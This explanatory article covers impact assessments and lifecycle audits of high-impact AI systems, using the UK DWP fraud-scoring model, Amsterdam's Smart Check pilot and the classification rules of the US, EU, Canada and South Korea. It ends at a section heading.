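# Lifecycle audits and impact assessments for high-impact AI systems

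## What AI audits and impact assessments are

An AI impact assessment is a documented analysis of how a planned or existing AI system may affect people, together with measures to reduce harm. In an AI audit, an auditor uses evidence to check a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and then reports findings. Governments, standards bodies and companies apply both mainly to high-impact AI systems, meaning systems whose use can significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Software that checks benefit applicants for fraud is a typical example. EU law and some other laws call such systems "high-risk".

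### A benefits model before and after it goes live

People who claim Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance if they cannot manage until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to score requests for fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record of December 2025, describes a classifier that learned from the outcomes of past requests. A high score sends the request to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model picked the case. The department also mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk, so that staff do not assume every request they review is suspect.

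An impact assessment examines the likely consequences of such a model before it goes live. Assessors consider whether there is enough fraud to justify scoring everybody, what happens to a claimant whom the model wrongly flags, how long that person waits for money, and whether they can appeal. They also consider whether earlier investigators looked harder at some groups than at others, which would skew the training data. Most of the answers at this stage are forecasts. Canadian federal departments answer similar questions on a standard form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which covers the reasons for automating, the duration and reversibility of the decision, the data, and the means of recourse.

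Once a model is in use, an assessment can measure its results for different groups. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, calculates the share of each group's requests that the model referred to staff as high risk and the share of those referred requests that staff then declined. It divides each rate by the rate for the largest group and treats a ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff declined their referred requests at only 0.58 times the rate. It referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and staff declined the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate (a ratio of 0.97). The referral ratio for claimants aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data and the department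 advises caution with that figure.

The published tables give only ratios, so this example uses invented rates. Suppose the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and staff decline 5 of those 10. Under the department's ratios, the model would then flag 28 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and staff would decline about 8 of them. Five people in the younger group and about 20 in the older group would have gone through a needless check.

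DWP acknowledged that the model was working less well than expected for some groups, and promised to retrain it. It also concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime. It reasoned that a human always makes the decision, that legitimate claimants flagged by the model waited a median of one extra day, and that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample.

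This analysis has two weaknesses. It counts a referral as correct when a DWP employee declines the payment, so the department is measuring its model against its own staff's decisions. The analysts also could measure only one of the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the others.

DWP does not call this exercise an audit, but it was one by the definition above because it had criteria, evidence and findings. How an organisation describes a system matters too. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of October 2026, the department stated that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks existing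 claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation, though a claimant who has to send in papers again may not feel the difference.

### Neighbouring terms

Model evaluation measures how well a model performs a task. The figure of 2.9 is an evaluation result that an auditor would want, but it doesn't show how much the model achieves. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* dates the model to May 2022 and puts its savings at an estimated £4.4 million. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP's most senior official told MPs that the model had saved under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Deciding whether those savings justify scoring claimants at all requires an impact assessment, because accuracy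 tests can't answer that question.

A privacy impact assessment is narrower. It examines what personal data an organisation collects, on what legal basis, who sees it and how long it is kept. A benefits model can handle data lawfully and still send the wrong people for checks. EU data protection law requires a version of this assessment, the data protection impact assessment, for processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues pointed out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) that organisations do not share these documents with the public, and that the procedure has no built-in review by outside researchers.

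In certification, a certification body issues a certificate confirming that a product or an organisation's management system meets a standard. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to control a type of risk. Its certificate is evidence about how the organisation works, but does not establish the error rate of any one model. Conformity assessment is a related legal procedure that shows a product meets the law's requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

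In practice, people use these labels loosely. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) define an impact assessment broadly as a structured process for understanding the implications of a proposed AI system, and note that existing versions range from open-ended questionnaires to graded scorecards. In the impact assessment field of its transparency record, DWP entered the conclusion of its fairness assessment, which examined the model nearly two years or more after it went into use.

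### The lifecycle, seen through one system

The lifecycle of an AI system includes design, data collection, development, testing, deployment, operation, change and retirement. Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation, is one of the few systems publicly documented through all of these stages. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on real applicants, and told its history in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

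Design began in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants were finding nothing wrong, and officials wanted to bother fewer people. They had data from about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, saw a danger that the model could learn from these data to flag members of an ethnic group as suspicious if caseworkers had made more mistakes with that group. During development, the team settled on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

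Even so, in the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to flag an applicant wrongly if the person had a non-Western nationality. The team changed the weights of cases in the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants ran the same risk of a wrongful flag, which was the city's chosen definition of fairness. DWP instead tests whether the groups that its model refers more often are also the groups where staff confirm more fraud. A model can do well on that test while innocent members of one group face more checks than innocent members of another. An auditor's findings therefore depend on which of the two criteria is chosen beforehand.

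By then Smart Check was, on paper, a well-examined system. *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch title), the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights and algorithms impact assessment and an ethics guide, and describes three steps of human review. In the spring of 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also reviewed. The reporters found that the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than the caseworkers at finding the files that deserved a second look. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

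A project summary on the research site openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account of the model. It reports that in the final evaluation the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, and this decided the matter. Staff asked for about a year to change the model and test it further, but the city official responsible for social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers alone, whose decisions, according to the city's analysis, had also been biased against women and Dutch nationals.

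This was one pilot of modest size, but it shows that an assessment from the design stage can go out of date. The team had tested for bias, corrected it and confirmed the correction, yet live applications undid the result within months.

### Who does the assessing

The provider of a system is the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. DWP and Amsterdam were both provider and deployer, because each built its model in-house. More often, a company sells the software and a public body or employer runs it. The provider then knows the training data, while the deployer knows the people the system is used on.

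Auditors classify audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as DWP did. In a second-party audit, a customer or partner does the examining, such as a city that inspects a vendor's product before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, an independent body does it.

Most assessments start with the project team, because its members can answer the questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to assemble a multidisciplinary team and has them consult their lawyers and privacy officials. Internal reviewers come next, such as a data protection officer or an internal audit unit. Audit and consulting firms sell outside opinions. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000, and Deloitte approved Smart Check before the pilot. Such a firm is outside the organisation but paid by it, so it is not fully independent. Certification bodies check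 organisations and products against standards. Notified bodies, which EU states designate, carry out conformity assessments where EU law requires an outside check.

Some examiners are not hired by the organisation they examine. Public audit offices look at government systems as part of their scrutiny of public money, and the National Audit Office has reported on DWP's model for this purpose. Specialised watchdogs follow up complaints. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, took up reports that the model disadvantaged certain nationalities. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the watchdog closed the matter with no further action, after DWP showed it classified material and it was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. This is only partly reassuring,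 because a model can refer non-UK nationals at more than twice the usual rate without nationality among its inputs, if other details of a claim correlate with nationality.

Researchers, campaigners and journalists have no powers of inspection and depend on what they can obtain. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom-of-information law to obtain an earlier 11-page internal analysis of the DWP model, as Computer Weekly reported in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the later transparency record, DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the scale of its use, citing an exemption in the same law. The reporters in Amsterdam had far better access and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with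 children, a disparity the city had not looked for.

### Where the idea came from

Impact assessments were used in other fields before they were applied to AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they go ahead with a major project, and gives the public a chance to comment. Privacy impact assessments later applied the same approach to personal data. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing.

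In April 2018, Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, widened the proposal to all automated decision systems in public agencies. Under their five-part scheme, an agency assesses its existing and planned systems, arranges for outside researchers to review them over time, gives public notice of the systems and assessments before it acquires anything, and invites comments. People can also challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. Reisman and colleagues wanted notice to come before acquisition because an agency is easiest to influence before it signs a contract. They also wanted to cover systems acquired without competitive bidding. In New Orleans, for example, the company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform for free, and the city council had seen little of it. They thought environmental impact assessments, the model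 for their scheme, had made agencies more alert to environmental problems but had by no means solved them.

Canada soon made these assessments mandatory for federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, and they publish the final result. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a paper on the spread of the method, describes the Canadian version as "checklist-style". The Canadian process keeps the self-assessment and publication from the AI Now proposal. Departments also record whom they consulted, but the form's instructions do not include a round of public comment on a draft.

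### The competing views

Views differ on who should examine a system like DWP's, and under what rules. Some would leave the task with the organisation, working under a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. They reason that its staff know the system and are the ones who can fix it. In Canada, the government writes the questions and attaches duties to the answers. The EU treats high-risk AI more like lifts or medical devices, and requires the provider to show that a product meets the rules before it reaches anyone. Advocates of a rights-based approach start with the claimants and would give them a real say, including over whether to build the system at all. Others would rely on independent auditors with access to the model and its data. Some oppose mandatory assessments altogether because they see them as a burden that produces paperwork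 and little safety.

Much of this disagreement is over two factual questions, whether organisations can assess themselves and whether outsiders do better. DWP and Amsterdam both found disparities when they tested their own models. Amsterdam shut its model down, while DWP kept its model running and promised to retrain it. Among outsiders, Deloitte approved Amsterdam's model, Smart Check. The city's Participation Council, made up of 15 benefit recipients and advocates with no access to the code, had called for an end to the project in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

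## How a system is classed as high-impact

A US federal agency that classes an AI system as high-impact has to test it, write an impact assessment, monitor it and offer people an appeal. These requirements don't apply to systems the agency doesn't class as high-impact. US agencies use a definition and a list of presumed uses, the EU uses a legal list with exemptions, and Canadian departments use a points score. Companies in South Korea classify their own systems and can ask a ministry to confirm the result. Under all four procedures, the organisation that builds or uses the system makes the initial classification.

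### The US test and its presumptions

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the rules for US federal agencies. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued it as memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights and privacy; access to things such as housing, credit and jobs; critical government services; health and safety; infrastructure; or strategic assets such as classified information.

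An agency first checks whether the system is within the memorandum's scope. The memorandum excludes software that only follows human-written rules, national security systems, and everyday products with some AI inside, such as word processors. Vought says no model is too simple to count. The agency then compares the use with 15 categories, which include medical diagnosis, crime forecasts, immigration risk assessments and the detection of fraud in government services. If the use matches a category and the output is a principal basis for what the agency does, the system is presumed to be high-impact. A use that matches no category can still meet the definition.

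An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer. The officer can reverse that conclusion at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of each exception, with its justification. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and some reclassified systems that month.

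Vought gives no measure for the word "principal" in the definition. (Colorado's legislators used "materially influence" instead.) Suppose a US agency ran a model like DWP's. Fraud detection is on the list, but an official could still argue that the score is not a principal basis for anything, because an employee who never sees it decides each request. But the definition covers actions as well as decisions, and the score largely determines whose payment has to wait for a check. The agency would also have to judge whether a median delay of one day is a "significant" effect. Human review doesn't settle the classification, since Vought allows for high-impact systems with and without it. He also says that AI that "merely informs" a decision can create risk, yet the safeguards apply to such AI only if its output is a principal basis.

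An agency can also accept the label and still drop some safeguards. Its Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver with a written risk assessment and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, in which the model's bias came back, could plausibly have qualified for this exemption.

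### The EU's list and its exemptions

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act sets out two ways for a system to be classed as "high-risk", and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply them. Under one, a system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I or a safety component of such a product, and the product must also undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. An AI function that stops a lift's doors from closing on people could qualify this way.

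According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the draft guidelines class a component as a safety component if it is meant to protect people or property, or if its failure would in practice endanger them. A manufacturer therefore can't change how such a component is classed by calling it a "performance optimiser".

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider compares the system's intended purpose with the specific uses listed under each area. Documentation, marketing and programming examples count as evidence of that purpose, along with the provider's own description. Paul, Weiss warns that a general clause in the terms of service forbidding high-risk uses will not keep a system out of the high-risk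 class if the other materials make those uses feasible and foreseeable. A business that adapts a general-purpose model for an Annex III use can become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

A match with Annex III isn't quite the end. Article 6(3) lets the provider conclude that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, provided it meets one of four conditions:

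- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. A program that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern is an example.
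- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

The exemption never applies to profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as performance at work or creditworthiness. The draft guidelines also cover AI agents, which carry out chains of steps with little supervision. If an agent as a whole fails the test, its provider cannot claim the exemption on the grounds that each step is harmless.

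A provider that uses the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In its 2025 package of amendments, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the Council and Parliament kept it in simplified form after the EU's data protection authorities objected.

The European Commission published the guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leave authoritative interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court will have few cases to rule on for some time, because the duties for Annex III systems begin only in December 2027.

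### Canada's score

Canadian federal departments rate a system's impact on a scale from Level I (little or none) to Level IV (very high), rather than simply classing it as high-impact or not. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assigns points to 65 questions about risk, with a maximum of 169. Questions about data (up to 55 points) and effects on people (up to 52) make up nearly two-thirds of that total, while the type of decision accounts for only 8 points. A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards.

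The department adds up the risk points to get the raw score. If its mitigation points reach at least 80% of the maximum, it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then converts the result to a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction. These invented cases show the effect:

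| Case | Risk points | Mitigation points | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point short of the deduction | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| Deduction earned | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| Full mitigation, higher risk | 105 | 77 | 89.25 | 53% | III |
| Six risk points lost to unknown answers | 84 | 61 | 84 | just under 50% | II |

The top two rows differ by only one mitigation point. A department with 20 mitigation points gets the same treatment as one with 61, and going from 62 to 77 brings no further reduction. The deduction also changes a system's level only when its risk score is near a boundary. A system with 90 risk points can drop a level, but one with 105 stays at Level III however many mitigation points its department earns.

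The last row follows from an instruction that departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is strict in the mitigation section, where an unknown safeguard earns little or nothing, but in the risk section not knowing the answer makes a system look safer. The data questions carry the most risk points, and a department that bought its software from a vendor may well be unable to answer some of them.

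Higher levels bring stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions. A department can lower its level only by completing a new questionnaire with updated information, not by adopting the measures that go with the level.

The fixed questions have a clear advantage over the word "principal" because an outsider can read the published answers, see where the points came from and dispute a particular answer. But the weights are a policy choice. A share of 53% is a position on the government's scale and does not measure the probability or amount of harm.

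### Confirmation by the Korean ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its drafters first used the term "high-risk" AI, then switched to "high-impact", which came from a Canadian bill that never became law. Under Article 33, as translated by Park (2026) in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a company that provides AI, or products and services using it, has to review in advance whether the AI is high-impact. "If necessary", it may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm.

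The company first checks whether the system is used in one of the ten areas the Act lists. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, public services, the evaluation of school pupils, and decisions that significantly affect people's rights, such as hiring and loan review. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the firm Yoon & Yang, explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the company's industry doesn't matter. For example, a car parts maker that uses AI to screen job applicants falls under hiring.

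It then has to judge significance, which Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) describes as weighing how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI raises the risk to them. According to Lee, frequency, the consequences of a malfunction and how much humans are actually involved also count. He advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove they did the review.

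A company that is still unsure can apply to the ministry online, with a description of the product and an overview of its training data. The ministry expects the company to have reached its own view first. The ministry can consult an expert committee, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. It generally has 30 days to reply and can extend this once by another 30 days. A separate support desk gives free advice but does not classify systems.

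The ministry's guideline makes the high-impact class much smaller than the Act might suggest. Park found that it largely leaves out systems where a human takes part in the decision, and reports the ministry as saying that few uses apart from highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify. The ministry also interprets the Act as covering companies that supply AI to others, but not those that only use it in their own work. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar that a bank that builds its own model to review loans could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duty even to tell them about the model. Kang did not accept that the law means this, and wanted the government to rule it out.

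The government intends to make the criteria more specific in the first half of 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

### One hiring tool, four answers

Suppose a vendor sells software that reads job applications, then scores and ranks the applicants. An employer receives 400 applications. A recruiter reads the 40 top-ranked files and invites 20 people to interview.

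In the United States, M-25-21 applies only if the employer is a federal agency. If it is, the tool matches a listed category, pre-employment screening. The recruiter never opened 360 of the files, so the ranking was a principal basis for rejecting those applicants. The agency would have a stronger argument that the tool is not high-impact if recruiters read all 400 files and used the ranking only to decide the reading order. It would then have to put that argument in writing and publish a summary.

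In the EU, the same classification applies to private and public employers. Annex III covers recruitment, including software that filters applications and evaluates candidates. Scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling, so the vendor cannot use the exemption for "preparatory" tasks, even if a recruiter reads every file and makes the final choice.

The Canadian questionnaire is for decisions about a department's "clients", and its instructions do not mention recruitment. If a department used it for this tool anyway, the result would be a numerical score. With 90 risk points, the tool would be at Level III if the department had 61 mitigation points and Level II if it had 62. The ranking's influence on the recruiter would be one of many factors in the score.

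The tool's classification is least certain in Korea. The Act's areas include hiring, but the ministry's guideline limits this to "fully automated hiring". Under that reading, the tool is not high-impact because a recruiter takes part. Lee, however, argues that if staff simply adopt the AI's ranking, a human name on the approval line will hardly show that the AI's influence was insignificant. Nobody read 360 of these applications, so it is hard to see what the recruiter's involvement meant for those applicants.

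Even if the Korean ministry classed the tool as high-impact, most of the duties would protect someone other than the applicants. In a similar example, Park finds that the vendor owes its duties to "users", and that the ministry counts the hiring company as the user. An impact assessment would consider applicants, but the Act only asks companies to endeavour to carry one out.

A tool that only corrects spelling in applications would probably not be classed as high-impact in the United States, the EU or Korea, and would score low in Canada. A tool that rejected applicants with no recruiter involved would be high-impact under the US, EU and Korean rules if they covered the organisation. The rules differ mostly on tools that narrow the choice of applicants and leave the final decision to a person, which is how many employers use AI.

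The lists of areas also differ. The American list includes pay, promotion, performance management and staff reassignment. Whether Korea's list covers these is still open to interpretation, and Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reports a bill that would add job placement, task allocation and personnel management to the Act.

### Thresholds for frontier models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use a different test, based partly on training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Korea's AI Basic Act also has a section on frontier models. Its decree sets the same figure of 10²⁶ and, as Park explains, adds two conditions: the system must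 use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be able to affect life, safety or fundamental rights broadly and significantly.

Computing operations and revenue are easier to count than influence on a decision, but they are almost unrelated to it. The hiring tool could run on a small statistical model that a laptop trains in minutes, and it would still decide who gets an interview. A frontier model trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations affects nobody's rights if it only drafts the minutes of staff meetings. Legislators chose the compute threshold to address dangers that come with general capability, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, which a developer has to consider before anyone knows how customers will use the model.

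The two kinds of law can apply to the same product. If the vendor builds its hiring tool on a frontier model, the developer of that model has frontier-safety duties, while the vendor is responsible for what the tool does to applicants. Passing the test under one kind of law doesn't show whether a system would pass the test under the other.

### How far people agree

A classification rule should give the same result whoever applies it. Researchers could test this simply by giving several teams the same system descriptions, having them classify each one independently, and counting how often they agree. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, and the existing evidence measures uncertainty about how to classify systems more than it measures disagreement between classifiers.

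The best-known figures are from early 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. The German organisation appliedAI classified 106 AI systems that companies used in functions such as marketing, finance and human resources. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, but even its specialists, with time to study the systems, could not place the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures reflect one group's reading of the draft before legislators had settled the exemption in Article 6(3), so they are now mainly of historical interest.

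ETNews' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026) reported that the support desk for Korea's AI Basic Act had received 461 online requests for advice by late September 2026. About a quarter (117) were about whether a system was high-impact, the second most common subject after transparency duties. This figure can't be used to estimate the share of all systems that are hard to classify, because companies with easy cases have little reason to write in. But the requests show that some companies were still unsure how to classify their systems eight months after the law took effect, and after the ministry had published a guideline with examples.

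Kang said it is unclear whether insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring count as high-impact. Kang also listed scores that staff only consult, where a company has to establish how much the score affected the outcome and the people using it may not know. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that "significant impact" can mean different things from different points of view. He wanted the criteria in binding law so that companies could predict how their systems would be classed.

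European providers will have to deal with a version of the same phrase, "significant risk of harm". The profiling rule spares them many of the hardest cases, because it is easier to establish whether a system evaluates people than how much its output swayed someone. But the rule also covers systems with very little influence on the outcome. The Canadian form breaks the judgment into many smaller ones, which should limit the effect of any single mistake, except near a boundary between levels, where one answer can change the result. Neither advantage has been tested much.

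### Who should classify

The case for letting organisations classify their own systems is mostly practical. They know what the software does and how staff use it. A ministry also could not examine every system, and a company that had to wait 30 or 60 days for every new use of AI would soon stop seeking approval. Supporters can add that an authority would base its decision largely on the company's own documents anyway.

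However, the organisation gains from a low classification, because it avoids tests, paperwork and sometimes delay. The people a mistake would harm have no part in the decision. Penalties can offset this incentive, but Korea's are small. Park puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, with investigations only in serious cases. EU authorities can re-examine a system that its provider has declared exempt, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but only if they learn of the system.

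Classification by an authority removes that incentive from the company and should make results more uniform, but it also makes them depend heavily on the authority's own aims. The Korean ministry is responsible for promoting the AI industry as well as regulating it, and its guideline narrowed the class for the whole country at once, which no single company could have done. When the ministry published its draft decree, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry complained that it would harm competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*.

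Nobody has compared the error rates of the two approaches. From what is known, the better arrangement is for the organisation to classify the system first, for an authority to have the power to reverse that decision, and for the reasons to be public whenever a system is classed as not high-impact. Publishing the reasons matters most, because an organisation that classes its system as high-impact faces further checks, while one that decides otherwise may never be questioned about it. US agencies must publish a summary of each exception, and EU providers must register each system they exempt. Canadian departments publish the completed questionnaire whatever the impact level. Article 33 of the Korean Act contains no such duty, so a rejected applicant may have no way of learning that the vendor considered whether its system was high-impact.

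## What a lifecycle audit covers and what triggers a new one

A lifecycle audit covers a system from the decision to build it until after the organisation has switched it off. Auditors go through the stages in order because faults that appear late often began in an earlier stage.

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for fraud checks, and an auditor obtains the results for 9,500 honest claimants. Of these, 7,600 belong to group A, and the model flagged 380 of them (5%). The other 1,900 belong to group B, and the model flagged 190 (10%). Overall, it flagged 570 of the 9,500, or 6%. That figure is close to group A's rate because four-fifths of the claimants are in group A. An agency that looked only at the overall rate would not notice that honest people in group B were twice as likely to face a check.

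The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 6.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With a tenth of the data and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 9.5, and the auditor could say little about the size of the gap.

### The stages

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | What is the system for, and does the law allow it? | Project proposal, legal advice, alternatives considered | Compare the expected benefit with the existing process | Nobody wrote down a measurable aim |
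| Data | Do the data suit the purpose? | Sources, dates, labels, breakdown by group | Check a sample of records against case files | Labels reflect the habits of past investigators |
| Development | Who made which design choices, and why? | List of inputs, design records, model documentation | Remove inputs one at a time and retrain | An input stands in for a protected characteristic |
| Pre-deployment testing | Does the system work well enough for every group? | Test data, results, limits set beforehand | Rerun the tests for each group | The team reports only an average |
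| Deployment and human oversight | Can staff spot and correct a bad output? | Training records, screen designs, override rates | Give staff cases with known errors | Staff accept nearly every output |
| Operation and monitoring | Does the system still perform as it did in tests? | Logs, outcomes, complaints, appeals | Compare live results with test results | Nobody checks the cases that the system passed over |
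| Modification | Do the earlier findings still hold? | Version history, supplier notices | Run the same cases through old and new versions | An update goes live untested |
| Retirement | What is left after the switch-off? | Retention list, open appeals, map of data flows | Trace every system that uses the outputs | Another program keeps using old scores |

In the fraud case, the auditor would start with why the agency uses the model. The rules that Vought issued require US agencies to support the expected benefit of a high-impact system with metrics or qualitative analysis and compare it with their existing process. So the auditor would check how many honest people the old procedure checked and how much fraud it found. If random checks on 6% of claimants found nearly as much fraud, the model has added a disparity while catching little extra fraud. The agency's lawyers would also have to explain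 whether benefits law allows it to delay a payment because of a score, and whether discrimination law protects group B.

The data may explain the gap. Suppose 4% of claimants in each group commit fraud, but past investigators checked 10% of group A and 20% of group B. They would have found fraud among 0.4% of group A and 0.8% of group B. If the developers treated every unchecked claim as honest, the model would have learned that group B was twice as risky. The auditor would ask how the agency chose which claims to investigate, and have someone who doesn't know each claimant's group reread a sample of the files.

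At the development stage, the auditor looks for the inputs that produce the gap. If it nearly disappears when the developers leave out, say, the number of recent address changes, the agency has to decide whether that input helps find enough fraud to be worth keeping. The cut-off score matters too, because with a higher one the model would flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that choosing which of these errors to avoid is a question about values, so an organisation has to state its values before anyone can answer it.

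If the team calculated the rates for each group before launch, the auditor asks what gap between groups it agreed to tolerate and who approved it. If the team didn't calculate them, somebody has to run the tests now, which is possible even if the vendor keeps its code secret. Vought tells agencies in that position to query the system and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. Results from the vendor are weaker evidence because the vendor is testing its own product.

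A flag's effect on a claimant depends on how staff handle it. With management's agreement, the auditor could put some wrongly flagged claims into the normal queue and count how many the staff clear. Waiting times also matter, because if staff clear group A's flagged claims in a day and group B's in three weeks, the harm is more unequal than the flag rates alone indicate. US agencies must periodically train operators on the specific system they use, so there should be training records to inspect.

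The auditor also has to ask how the agency knows that these 9,500 people were honest. The agency can know this only if it checked some claims that the model did not flag, preferably a random sample. Otherwise it has probably counted some undetected fraudsters as honest. The auditor can also look at appeals. If claimants in group B win their appeals more often, staff may be repeating the model's mistakes. If the agency has kept old versions of the model, the auditor can run the same claims through each one to find when the gap appeared.

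If the agency then retires the model, it still needs the model version, the cut-off and the logs for each flagged claim so that it can explain a decision to someone who challenges it a year later. But data protection law limits how long it may keep personal data, so the auditor should expect a list of what the agency is keeping, why, and until when. The agency also needs to name a team that can decide pending appeals without the score.

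Dependent systems are harder to find. The 190 people in group B may still have a fraud marker on file that a debt-collection program reads. If the agency trains a successor on the old outcomes, the gap could come back. The replacement also needs an audit, even if caseworkers take over the work, as in Amsterdam.

### SMACTR, a procedure for internal audits

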